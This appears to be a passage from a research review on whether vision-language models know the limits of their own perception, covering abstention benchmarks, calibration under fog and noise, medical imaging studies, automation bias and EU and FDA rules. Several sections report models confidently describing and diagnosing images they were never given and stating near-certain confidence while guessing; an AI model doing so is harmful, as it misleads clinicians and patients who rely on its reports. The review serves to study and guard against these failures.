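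*From Knowing to Abstaining* (He and Chen, 2026) tested models without the pressure of the robot prompt, giving them only a photograph and a question. Half of the questions were unanswerable. Eight open models declined 11% of the unanswerable questions, and three commercial models declined 16%. When asked whether each question was answerable, the open models identified 78% of the unanswerable ones and the commercial models 95%. The open models also wrongly rejected 23% of the answerable questions, and the commercial models 32%, but the gap between correct and false rejections still grew from 11 to 55 points for the open models and from 14 to 63 for the commercial ones. So models can judge fairly well whether a question is answerable when asked, but they rarely apply that judgement unprompted.

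The expression account fits Gemini 3.1 Pro better than Qwen3-VL 8B, although most of the evidence for it comes from Qwen's activations. On the corrected benchmark, the guided prompt barely raised Qwen's score, and Qwen still declined only 8% of the questions about videos that stopped early. The steering results come from the original test, where the guided prompt helped Qwen more. Researchers outside Google can't probe Gemini to check for the same signal.

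### Unsolvable questions about single images

*Unsolvable Problem Detection* (2024) introduced MM-UPD, an older single-image test with three kinds of unsolvable multiple-choice problem: the correct option is missing, the options don't fit the question, or the question doesn't fit the image. Most models struggled with them, including GPT-4V, then OpenAI's leading VLM.

Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) used MM-UPD in *Dr. No* to test a form of steering on LLaVA-1.6 Mistral 7B. They found some internal features that were active when the model correctly abstained and others that were active when it correctly answered, then strengthened the abstention features and weakened the answering ones. Steering improved the balance between answering and abstaining most clearly when the question didn't fit the image or the options. When only the correct option was missing, rejecting answers with low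 confidence scores was still competitive with steering. Hasanov and colleagues conclude that no single signal controls abstention, which agrees with the weak transfer from chaotic scenes.

A good result on MM-UPD doesn't prove that a model checked the image. He and Chen trained a classifier on the question and options alone, and it identified with 90% accuracy which problems were unsolvable. For their own benchmark, they removed questions whose wording revealed the answer, until a similar classifier did no better than chance.

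Models seem to have more trouble with partial evidence than with missing evidence. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) reports that models abstain when the image or text they need is absent, but try to answer when it is degraded or contradictory. In *Seeing Isn't Knowing* (2026), which uses spatial questions about partly hidden scenes, no model scored above 55% on both recall (the share of unanswerable questions it abstained on) and precision (the share of its abstentions that were correct).

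### How fog affects answers, confidence and abstention

Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, removed the evidence gradually. They added simulated fog or water to 1,000 photographs and asked five open models, with 2 to 5 billion parameters, to identify an object in a red box from four options. In separate runs, they added a fifth option, either "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide" or "I don't know". These are the results for Qwen3-VL-2B in fog:

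| Visibility | Accuracy | Answer probability | Stated confidence | Chose "too unclear" | Chose "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear photograph | 99% | 100% | 95% | 1% | 0% |
| 62.5 m | 97% | 99% | 95% | 8% | 1% |
| 15.6 m | 74% | 91% | 93% | 44% | 19% |
| 7.8 m | 38% | 82% | 90% | 85% | 53% |
| 1.95 m | 25% | 81% | 90% | 93% | 64% |

At 1.95 metres, the model was guessing, but its stated confidence had dropped by only 5 points, much as Ferdous found in low light. Fauzan and Surya measure this lag by comparing the visibility at which accuracy has fallen halfway to chance with the visibility at which confidence has done so:

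blind-spot width = log₁₀(visibility for accuracy / visibility for confidence)

For Qwen3-VL-4B, accuracy reached the halfway point at 12.1 metres, but answer probability had not reached it even at 1.95 metres. The ratio of the two distances is therefore at least 6.2, and the width at least 0.79. Three of the other models had similar or larger gaps. The fifth, SmolVLM2, was underconfident even on clear photographs.

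Abstention tracked the loss of visibility much better than confidence did, but it depended on how the option was worded. Even with a blank grey image, Qwen3-VL-2B chose to abstain only 45% of the time when the option was "I don't know", compared with 85% when it was "too unclear". The wording made little difference for Gemma. SmolVLM2 chose "too unclear" for 96% of the clear photographs, although it identified 85% of the objects correctly without that option.

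The form of the question mattered even more. When Fauzan and Surya asked whether the object was, say, a dog, and offered "yes", "no" and "too unclear", the four confident models almost never chose "too unclear" at 1.95 metres and answered "no" instead. Fauzan and Surya call the abstain option "a cue, not a capability". A model that declines to name an object it can't see may therefore still deny that the object is a dog.

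They tested only small models on images with artificial fog, and have no human results for comparison. They suggest estimating visibility separately and abstaining before the VLM receives the question, though they haven't tested this. Such a check might catch fog, but not a wall that hides the outcome in a sharp picture.

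## What poor self-knowledge means for high-stakes use

Nemitz and colleagues write that their results have "direct implications for high-stakes deployment", where trust depends on a model being predictable and consistent with itself. They have a point, because if a model breaks a rule it has just written, nobody can use that rule to predict its answers. But they tested models on coloured line drawings, so their results don't show how often a VLM misses a fracture or misreads a road sign. The harm also depends on how people use the model, since a hospital that never relies on a model's stated rules is little affected when the model breaks one.

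Each kind of self-knowledge supports a different decision:

| Self-knowledge | Decision that relies on it | Result if it is poor |
|---|---|---|
| Stated rules and written reasoning | A reviewer reads the explanation and accepts the answer | The reviewer approves an answer for reasons that didn't produce it |
| Confidence in an answer | The system releases confident answers without review | Wrong answers reach patients unchecked |
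| Forecasts for a kind of task | The system refers hard kinds of case to a specialist | Hard cases stay with a model that can't handle them |
| Recognising missing evidence | The system rejects an inadequate image | The patient gets a finding that the image doesn't support |

The colour study concerns only stated rules. The evidence on forecasts also comes from outside medicine. Kim and Moon found that using a model's own forecasts to decide which general visual tasks to hand off was barely better than choosing at random. Medical researchers have mostly studied confidence and missing images.

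### Diagnoses from images that aren't there

In *Mirage* (2026), Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues at Stanford University asked models questions about images without supplying the images. The questions covered 20 categories in medicine, science and everyday vision. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, described visual details without expressing doubt in more than 60% of cases on average. With the kind of extra instructions benchmark testers often use, most models did so 90 to 100% of the time. The researchers call these descriptions "mirages".

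Researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of medical image, such as a chest X-ray or a heart tracing, without supplying the images. They repeated this 200 times for each kind. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common results, but diagnoses of disease, taken together, outnumbered them. Many were for urgent conditions, such as a heart attack or melanoma. A failed upload could therefore produce a false alarm that looks like an ordinary report.

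A model may invent disease when an image is missing, even though most people are healthy. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) suggests that people usually ask about an image because it shows something noteworthy, so a model that fills in a missing image will tend to include something noteworthy too.

Some models deny disease rather than invent it when the image is unusable. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, asked open models whether a radiograph showed a particular finding. Google's Gemma-4-26B declined every such question when it was given no radiograph. When shown a photograph of a cat, it mostly replied that there was no chest. Qwen3-VL-32B and MedGemma-1.5-4B, a medical model from Google, answered "no" about the cat every time. That answer is correct for the photograph, but software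 that recorded it would list the patient as free of disease. Fauzan and Surya found the same pattern with foggy images.

Images in clinics are more often of poor quality than missing. In *Beyond the Evidence Boundary*, Hao and Floresca (2026) added noise or blur in steps to medical images on which MedGemma was confident and correct. They looked for the level at which the share of confident, correct answers fell to the score from always giving the most common answer. At that level, MedGemma still answered instead of abstaining in 16 to 100% of cases, depending on the dataset and the kind of damage.

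That range comes from one model, because the other two tested were hardly ever both confident and correct, even on clean images. The level was also set for each group of images, so some individual images may still have shown enough to justify an answer. Probes predicted from MedGemma's activations whether it would answer or abstain, with AUROCs of 0.895 to 0.994, but that is different from detecting whether the image was good enough.

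### High scores without the image

Benchmarks can hide this problem, because models often get the right answer without the image. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues at Microsoft Research, 2025) tested six models on image quizzes from two medical journals, NEJM and JAMA. GPT-5 scored 80.9% on the NEJM questions with the images and 67.6% without them. On the JAMA questions, it scored 86.6% with the images and 82.9% without them. The questions include a short case history, so a good doctor could also answer some of them from the text.

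To exclude questions that can be answered without the image, the researchers chose 175 from NEJM that clinicians agreed required it. GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the image and 37.7% without it, compared with 20% for guessing. The answer options seem to have supplied clues. When the researchers replaced all four wrong options with irrelevant ones, GPT-5's score without images fell to 20%, even though the change should have made the questions easier for a model that knew the answers.

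GPT-4o scored only 3.4% on these questions without images, mostly because it refused to answer. That score would put it last on a leaderboard, but a hospital would want it to refuse. Replacing one wrong option with "Unknown" raised the models' scores by roughly 5 to 8 points. The models evidently ruled out "Unknown", which left one fewer option to consider, and seldom chose it to abstain.

Other studies also found that models keep much of their accuracy without images. *Assessing accuracy and legitimacy of multimodal large language models* reports that o3 scored 72% with images and 67% without on 233 questions from Japan's radiology board examination. Asadi and colleagues found that four leading models kept, on average, 70 to 80% of their accuracy across six benchmarks when the images were missing.

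That last figure includes lucky guesses, so it sounds worse than it is. On yes-or-no questions, a model that scores 70% with images and guesses at random without them keeps 71% of its accuracy. But luck can't explain another of their results. They trained a small text-only model on the public questions from a chest X-ray benchmark. On held-out questions, it beat every leading VLM and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. It had learned patterns in how the benchmark's questions were written, and those patterns would be useless with real patients.

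### Does a correct answer depend on the radiograph?

A model that can answer without an image may still use the image when it has one. Gu and colleagues tested this on 40 questions by swapping in an image that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. They interpret the drop as a sign of brittle associations between images and answers. However, 51.7% is far above chance, so the model often followed the new image. Gu and colleagues also acknowledge that the new images may have been harder to read.

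Lotfinia and colleagues ran a larger test with 2,548 yes-or-no questions. They replaced each radiograph with another patient's, in which the finding in question was either the same or different. A model that uses the relevant evidence should change its answer when the finding changes and keep it otherwise.

They also report balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy on questions where the finding is present and accuracy on questions where it is absent. A model that always answers "yes" scores 50%. The first column below covers only questions that need the image. The other two columns show how many originally correct answers changed.

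| System | Balanced accuracy | Changed, same finding | Changed, opposite finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 63.4% | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 61.0% | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 57.4% | 23.9% | 53.5% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 48.9% | 13.6% | 15.0% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 50.0% | 0% | 0% |
| MedGemma-27B-text (sees no image) | 53.0% | 0% | 0% |
| RAD-DINO classifier (sees only the image) | 66.0% | 17.7% | 59.5% |

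LLaVA-Med, a model built for medicine, answered "yes" to every question. Gemma, Qwen and MedGemma-1.5 used the image but left about half of their correct answers unchanged when the finding was reversed. The RAD-DINO classifier can't rely on the question's wording, yet it also left about 40% of its correct answers unchanged. So priors don't explain all of these failures, and some probably happen because the findings are hard to see.

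The same comparison helps interpret another of their tests, in which they blacked out the region that radiologists had marked as showing the finding. This changed 17.5 to 33.5% of the correct answers from Gemma, Qwen and MedGemma-1.5. Covering a similar area elsewhere changed only 10 to 15%, so the marked region mattered. But covering that region changed just 6.3% of the classifier's correct answers. An answer that stays the same after the blackout may therefore come from other signs in the image.

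The models were no more confident in correct answers that depended on the marked region than in correct answers that didn't, so a reviewer can't take high confidence as a sign that the model used the right evidence. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the models scored 50 to 73%.

### Confidence on medical images

*Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (Byun, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on three sets of questions about medical images, mostly radiology. It measured confidence by agreement among 20 replies. Every model was overconfident. Average confidence ranged from 64 to 95%, while accuracy ranged from 43 to 65%. Larger models weren't reliably better calibrated. Qwen3-VL-32B, the most accurate, had an average confidence of 95% and was right 65% of the time.

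Stated confidence can be even less informative. *Separating Capability from Confidence* (2026) reports that one medical VLM gave full confidence in 1,060 of 1,061 cases and another in all 1,061, so a confidence threshold would be useless.

In *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline*, Haupt, Weiß and colleagues (2026) found much the same when they tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on wrist X-rays from 1,000 children, half of whom had fractures. Gemini gave 90% confidence for 99.4% of the images. Claude's average confidence was 79% whether it was right or wrong.

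GPT-4o's average stated confidence was higher when it was wrong (65%) than when it was right (56%). It tended to give high numbers with "yes" and low numbers with "no", so it may have been giving the chance of a fracture instead of its confidence in the answer. Even then, the numbers wouldn't have been useful, since its yes-or-no answers were no better than chance. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

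*Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested three newer models and GPT-4o on 94 quiz cases, asking each question 20 times. It compared the confidence stated in the first reply, the agreement among replies, and a combined score, which is the share of replies that chose an option multiplied by their average stated confidence. If 15 of 20 replies choose an option with an average stated confidence of 80%, the option's combined score is 0.75 × 80%, or 60%.

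| Model | Accuracy, majority of 20 | AUROC, stated | AUROC, agreement | AUROC, combined | ECE, stated | ECE, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72% | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.208 | 0.122 |
| GPT-5 | 68% | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.176 | 0.098 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55% | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.340 | 0.192 |
| GPT-4o | 47% | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.468 | 0.356 |

Han and colleagues consider the combined score the most reliable of the three. It had the lowest calibration error for GPT-5 and Claude, but multiplying two fractions always gives a number lower than either, which improves the calibration of any overconfident model. The improvements in ranking are mostly small for a sample of 94 cases, and for Claude the first stated confidence ranked answers slightly better. The researchers devised the score on these cases, so they recommend testing it on others.

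### What a threshold lets through

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 cases and a VLM that answers 700 of them correctly. The hospital automatically accepts the 600 answers with more than 90% stated confidence and refers the rest to radiologists. The table compares a model that is right on 90% of its accepted answers with one that is right on 75%.

| | Automated answers 90% right | Automated answers 75% right |
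|---|---|---|
| Automated, right | 540 | 450 |
| Automated, wrong | 60 | 150 |
| Referred, model right | 160 | 250 |
| Referred, model wrong | 240 | 150 |

Both models are equally accurate overall, and the same number of answers pass the threshold, but the second model lets through 90 more errors. This is because its confidence is a worse guide to which cases need review.

If radiologists are right in 85% of cases of every kind, they get 60 of the 400 referred cases wrong. The total is then 120 errors with the first model and 210 with the second, compared with 150 if the radiologists read all 1,000 cases themselves. Automation reduces errors in this example only if the automated answers are right more often than the radiologists would be on the same cases.

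An average can also hide which patients the errors affect. If 60 of the 600 automated cases have a disease and the model calls all 600 normal, 90% of its answers are right, but it misses every sick patient. A hospital therefore needs to know how many of the automated answers are right and how many sick patients they miss.

### Thresholds from local data

A hospital can check the model's answers against known diagnoses from its own patients before trusting a threshold. It can also replace each level of stated confidence with the accuracy it observes at that level. Byun and colleagues did this with Platt scaling, which fits a curve from confidence scores to the chance of being right. For models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, it reduced the average ECE of stated confidence from 0.243 to 0.038 on closed questions (such as yes-or-no) and from 0.419 to 0.042 on open ones.

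In the example, such a conversion would show that the second model's "90%" means about 75%. If the hospital accepts only answers that are at least 90% likely to be right, it would then automatically accept few or none of the model's answers, which is safer but saves little or no work.

Rescaling can't change how the answers are ranked, so Byun and colleagues also added a score for whether an answer seems grounded in the image. They take this score from methods that compare a model's output before and after altering the image. AUROC rose by 5.3 points on average, with the largest gains on open-ended questions.

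The local sample also has to be large enough. If a hospital checks 200 automated answers and finds 20 errors, the true error rate could plausibly be from about 7 to 15%. A new scanner or a different mix of patients could make that estimate out of date. In Ferdous's food photographs, confidence that matched accuracy on clear pictures was badly wrong in low light.

### Agreement and outside checks

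Checking whether a model's repeated answers agree requires no labelled cases, but it can't catch an error that the model makes every time. Han and colleagues suggest that this is why a majority vote didn't improve Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy. Collecting repeated answers is also slow. GPT-5 took 71 seconds on average to answer a case once and about 29 minutes to answer it 20 times, though about ten answers gave similar results.

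Software outside the VLM can check whether the image is usable and withhold the answer if it isn't, without relying on the VLM to detect the problem. *Detect Before You Leap* (2026) describes a detector for blank and unrelated images. When asked where a large mass was coming from, a VLM answered "the pituitary gland" whether it was given the relevant image, an unrelated one or a blank one. The detector blocked the last two answers. In the paper's tests, withholding the 30% of answers with the lowest detector confidence removed more than half of the remaining mirages.

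Hospitals can also use outside estimates of accuracy when they choose a model, but the test questions must require looking at the image. In the study by Lotfinia and colleagues, the text-only version of MedGemma scored 91.8% on a group of questions in which the finding was always present, so always answering "yes" would have scored 100%. A buyer who saw only the 91.8% might conclude that the model reads radiographs well.

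### Do reviewers catch the errors?

Human review is the usual safeguard when a model's own warnings are unreliable, but people often follow wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were about 82% and 46%.

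Explanations may not help users catch a model's errors. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 clinicians written cases with chest X-rays. Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were right 73% of the time. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points. When the model also highlighted the parts of the image behind its prediction, accuracy was 9.1 points below the level without AI, which was not a statistically significant improvement over predictions alone.

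Neither study used written reasoning from a VLM, so they don't show how much fluent text adds to the problem, but it could make errors harder to spot. Asadi and colleagues report that their text-only model, which never saw an X-ray, wrote explanations comparable to the benchmark's own and sometimes indistinguishable from them. A reviewer who read only the explanation would have little chance of noticing that the model hadn't seen the image. Reviewers would be better protected if they looked at the image and recorded their own opinion before seeing the model's answer, though this would lose much of the time the model saves.

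Some researchers try to direct reviewers to the statements most likely to be wrong. *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) trains models to attach a confidence score to a whole radiology report or to each sentence. Reliable scores could save reviewers time, but unreliable scores could be worse than none, because reviewers would spend the least time on errors that had been given high confidence.

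### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, which include many medical devices. Three articles matter most here:

- **Article 13** requires instructions that tell users how accurate the system is, how the provider measured this, and which foreseeable circumstances could affect it.
- **Article 14** requires a design that lets people oversee the system, understand its limits and override it. It specifically mentions the risk that people rely on the output too much.
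- **Article 15** requires an appropriate and consistent level of accuracy throughout the system's life, and requires the provider to declare the accuracy figures in the instructions.

None of these articles requires a system to state calibrated confidence or to describe accurately how it reached an answer. The provider and the people who use the system have the duty to know its limits.

These requirements do not apply yet. The National Law Review (2026) reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

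In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that analyses medical images for diagnosis as a medical device. In its 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, the FDA asks manufacturers to describe their training and test data, report performance for relevant groups of patients, explain the device's limitations to users, and plan how to monitor it after release. Manufacturers can also get advance approval for specified changes to a model. Draft guidance isn't binding, but it indicates what the agency expects. Like the EU's rules, the guidance relies mainly on outside evidence of how a device performs.

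### Can a system be safe without introspection?

Both sets of rules fit a common reply to worries about self-knowledge, that a system can be safe even if it describes itself badly, as long as people have tested it thoroughly from outside. Doctors use blood tests, which don't explain their results, because they know how often the tests are wrong.

Haupt and colleagues, for example, trained an ordinary image classifier on other children's wrist X-rays from the same collection. It was right for 82% of the 1,000 children, while the three VLMs were right for 50 to 55%. The classifier produces no stated rule or written reasoning, but its probabilities were fairly well calibrated. It missed a quarter of the fractures, but the hospital would know this rate from the test and could plan for it. Another hospital would have to repeat the test on its own patients.

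Testing a system before use works best as a substitute for self-knowledge when the system has one narrow task. A general VLM accepts almost any image and question, so nobody can test every use in advance, and a supplier may replace the model after a hospital has tested it. Testing also gives average error rates, while a radiologist needs to know which patient's result is wrong. Good self-knowledge would help most in these situations, but it is also hard to confirm there, because a model's confidence scores need testing on the same kinds of case as its answers.

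The colour study therefore gives hospitals a reason not to count a model's stated rules as a safeguard, but it doesn't show that the model is too inaccurate to use. A hospital could accept everything Nemitz and colleagues found and still approve a VLM for one kind of X-ray, if the model had done well on the hospital's own cases, separate software rejected unusable images, and the hospital kept checking a sample of the automated answers.
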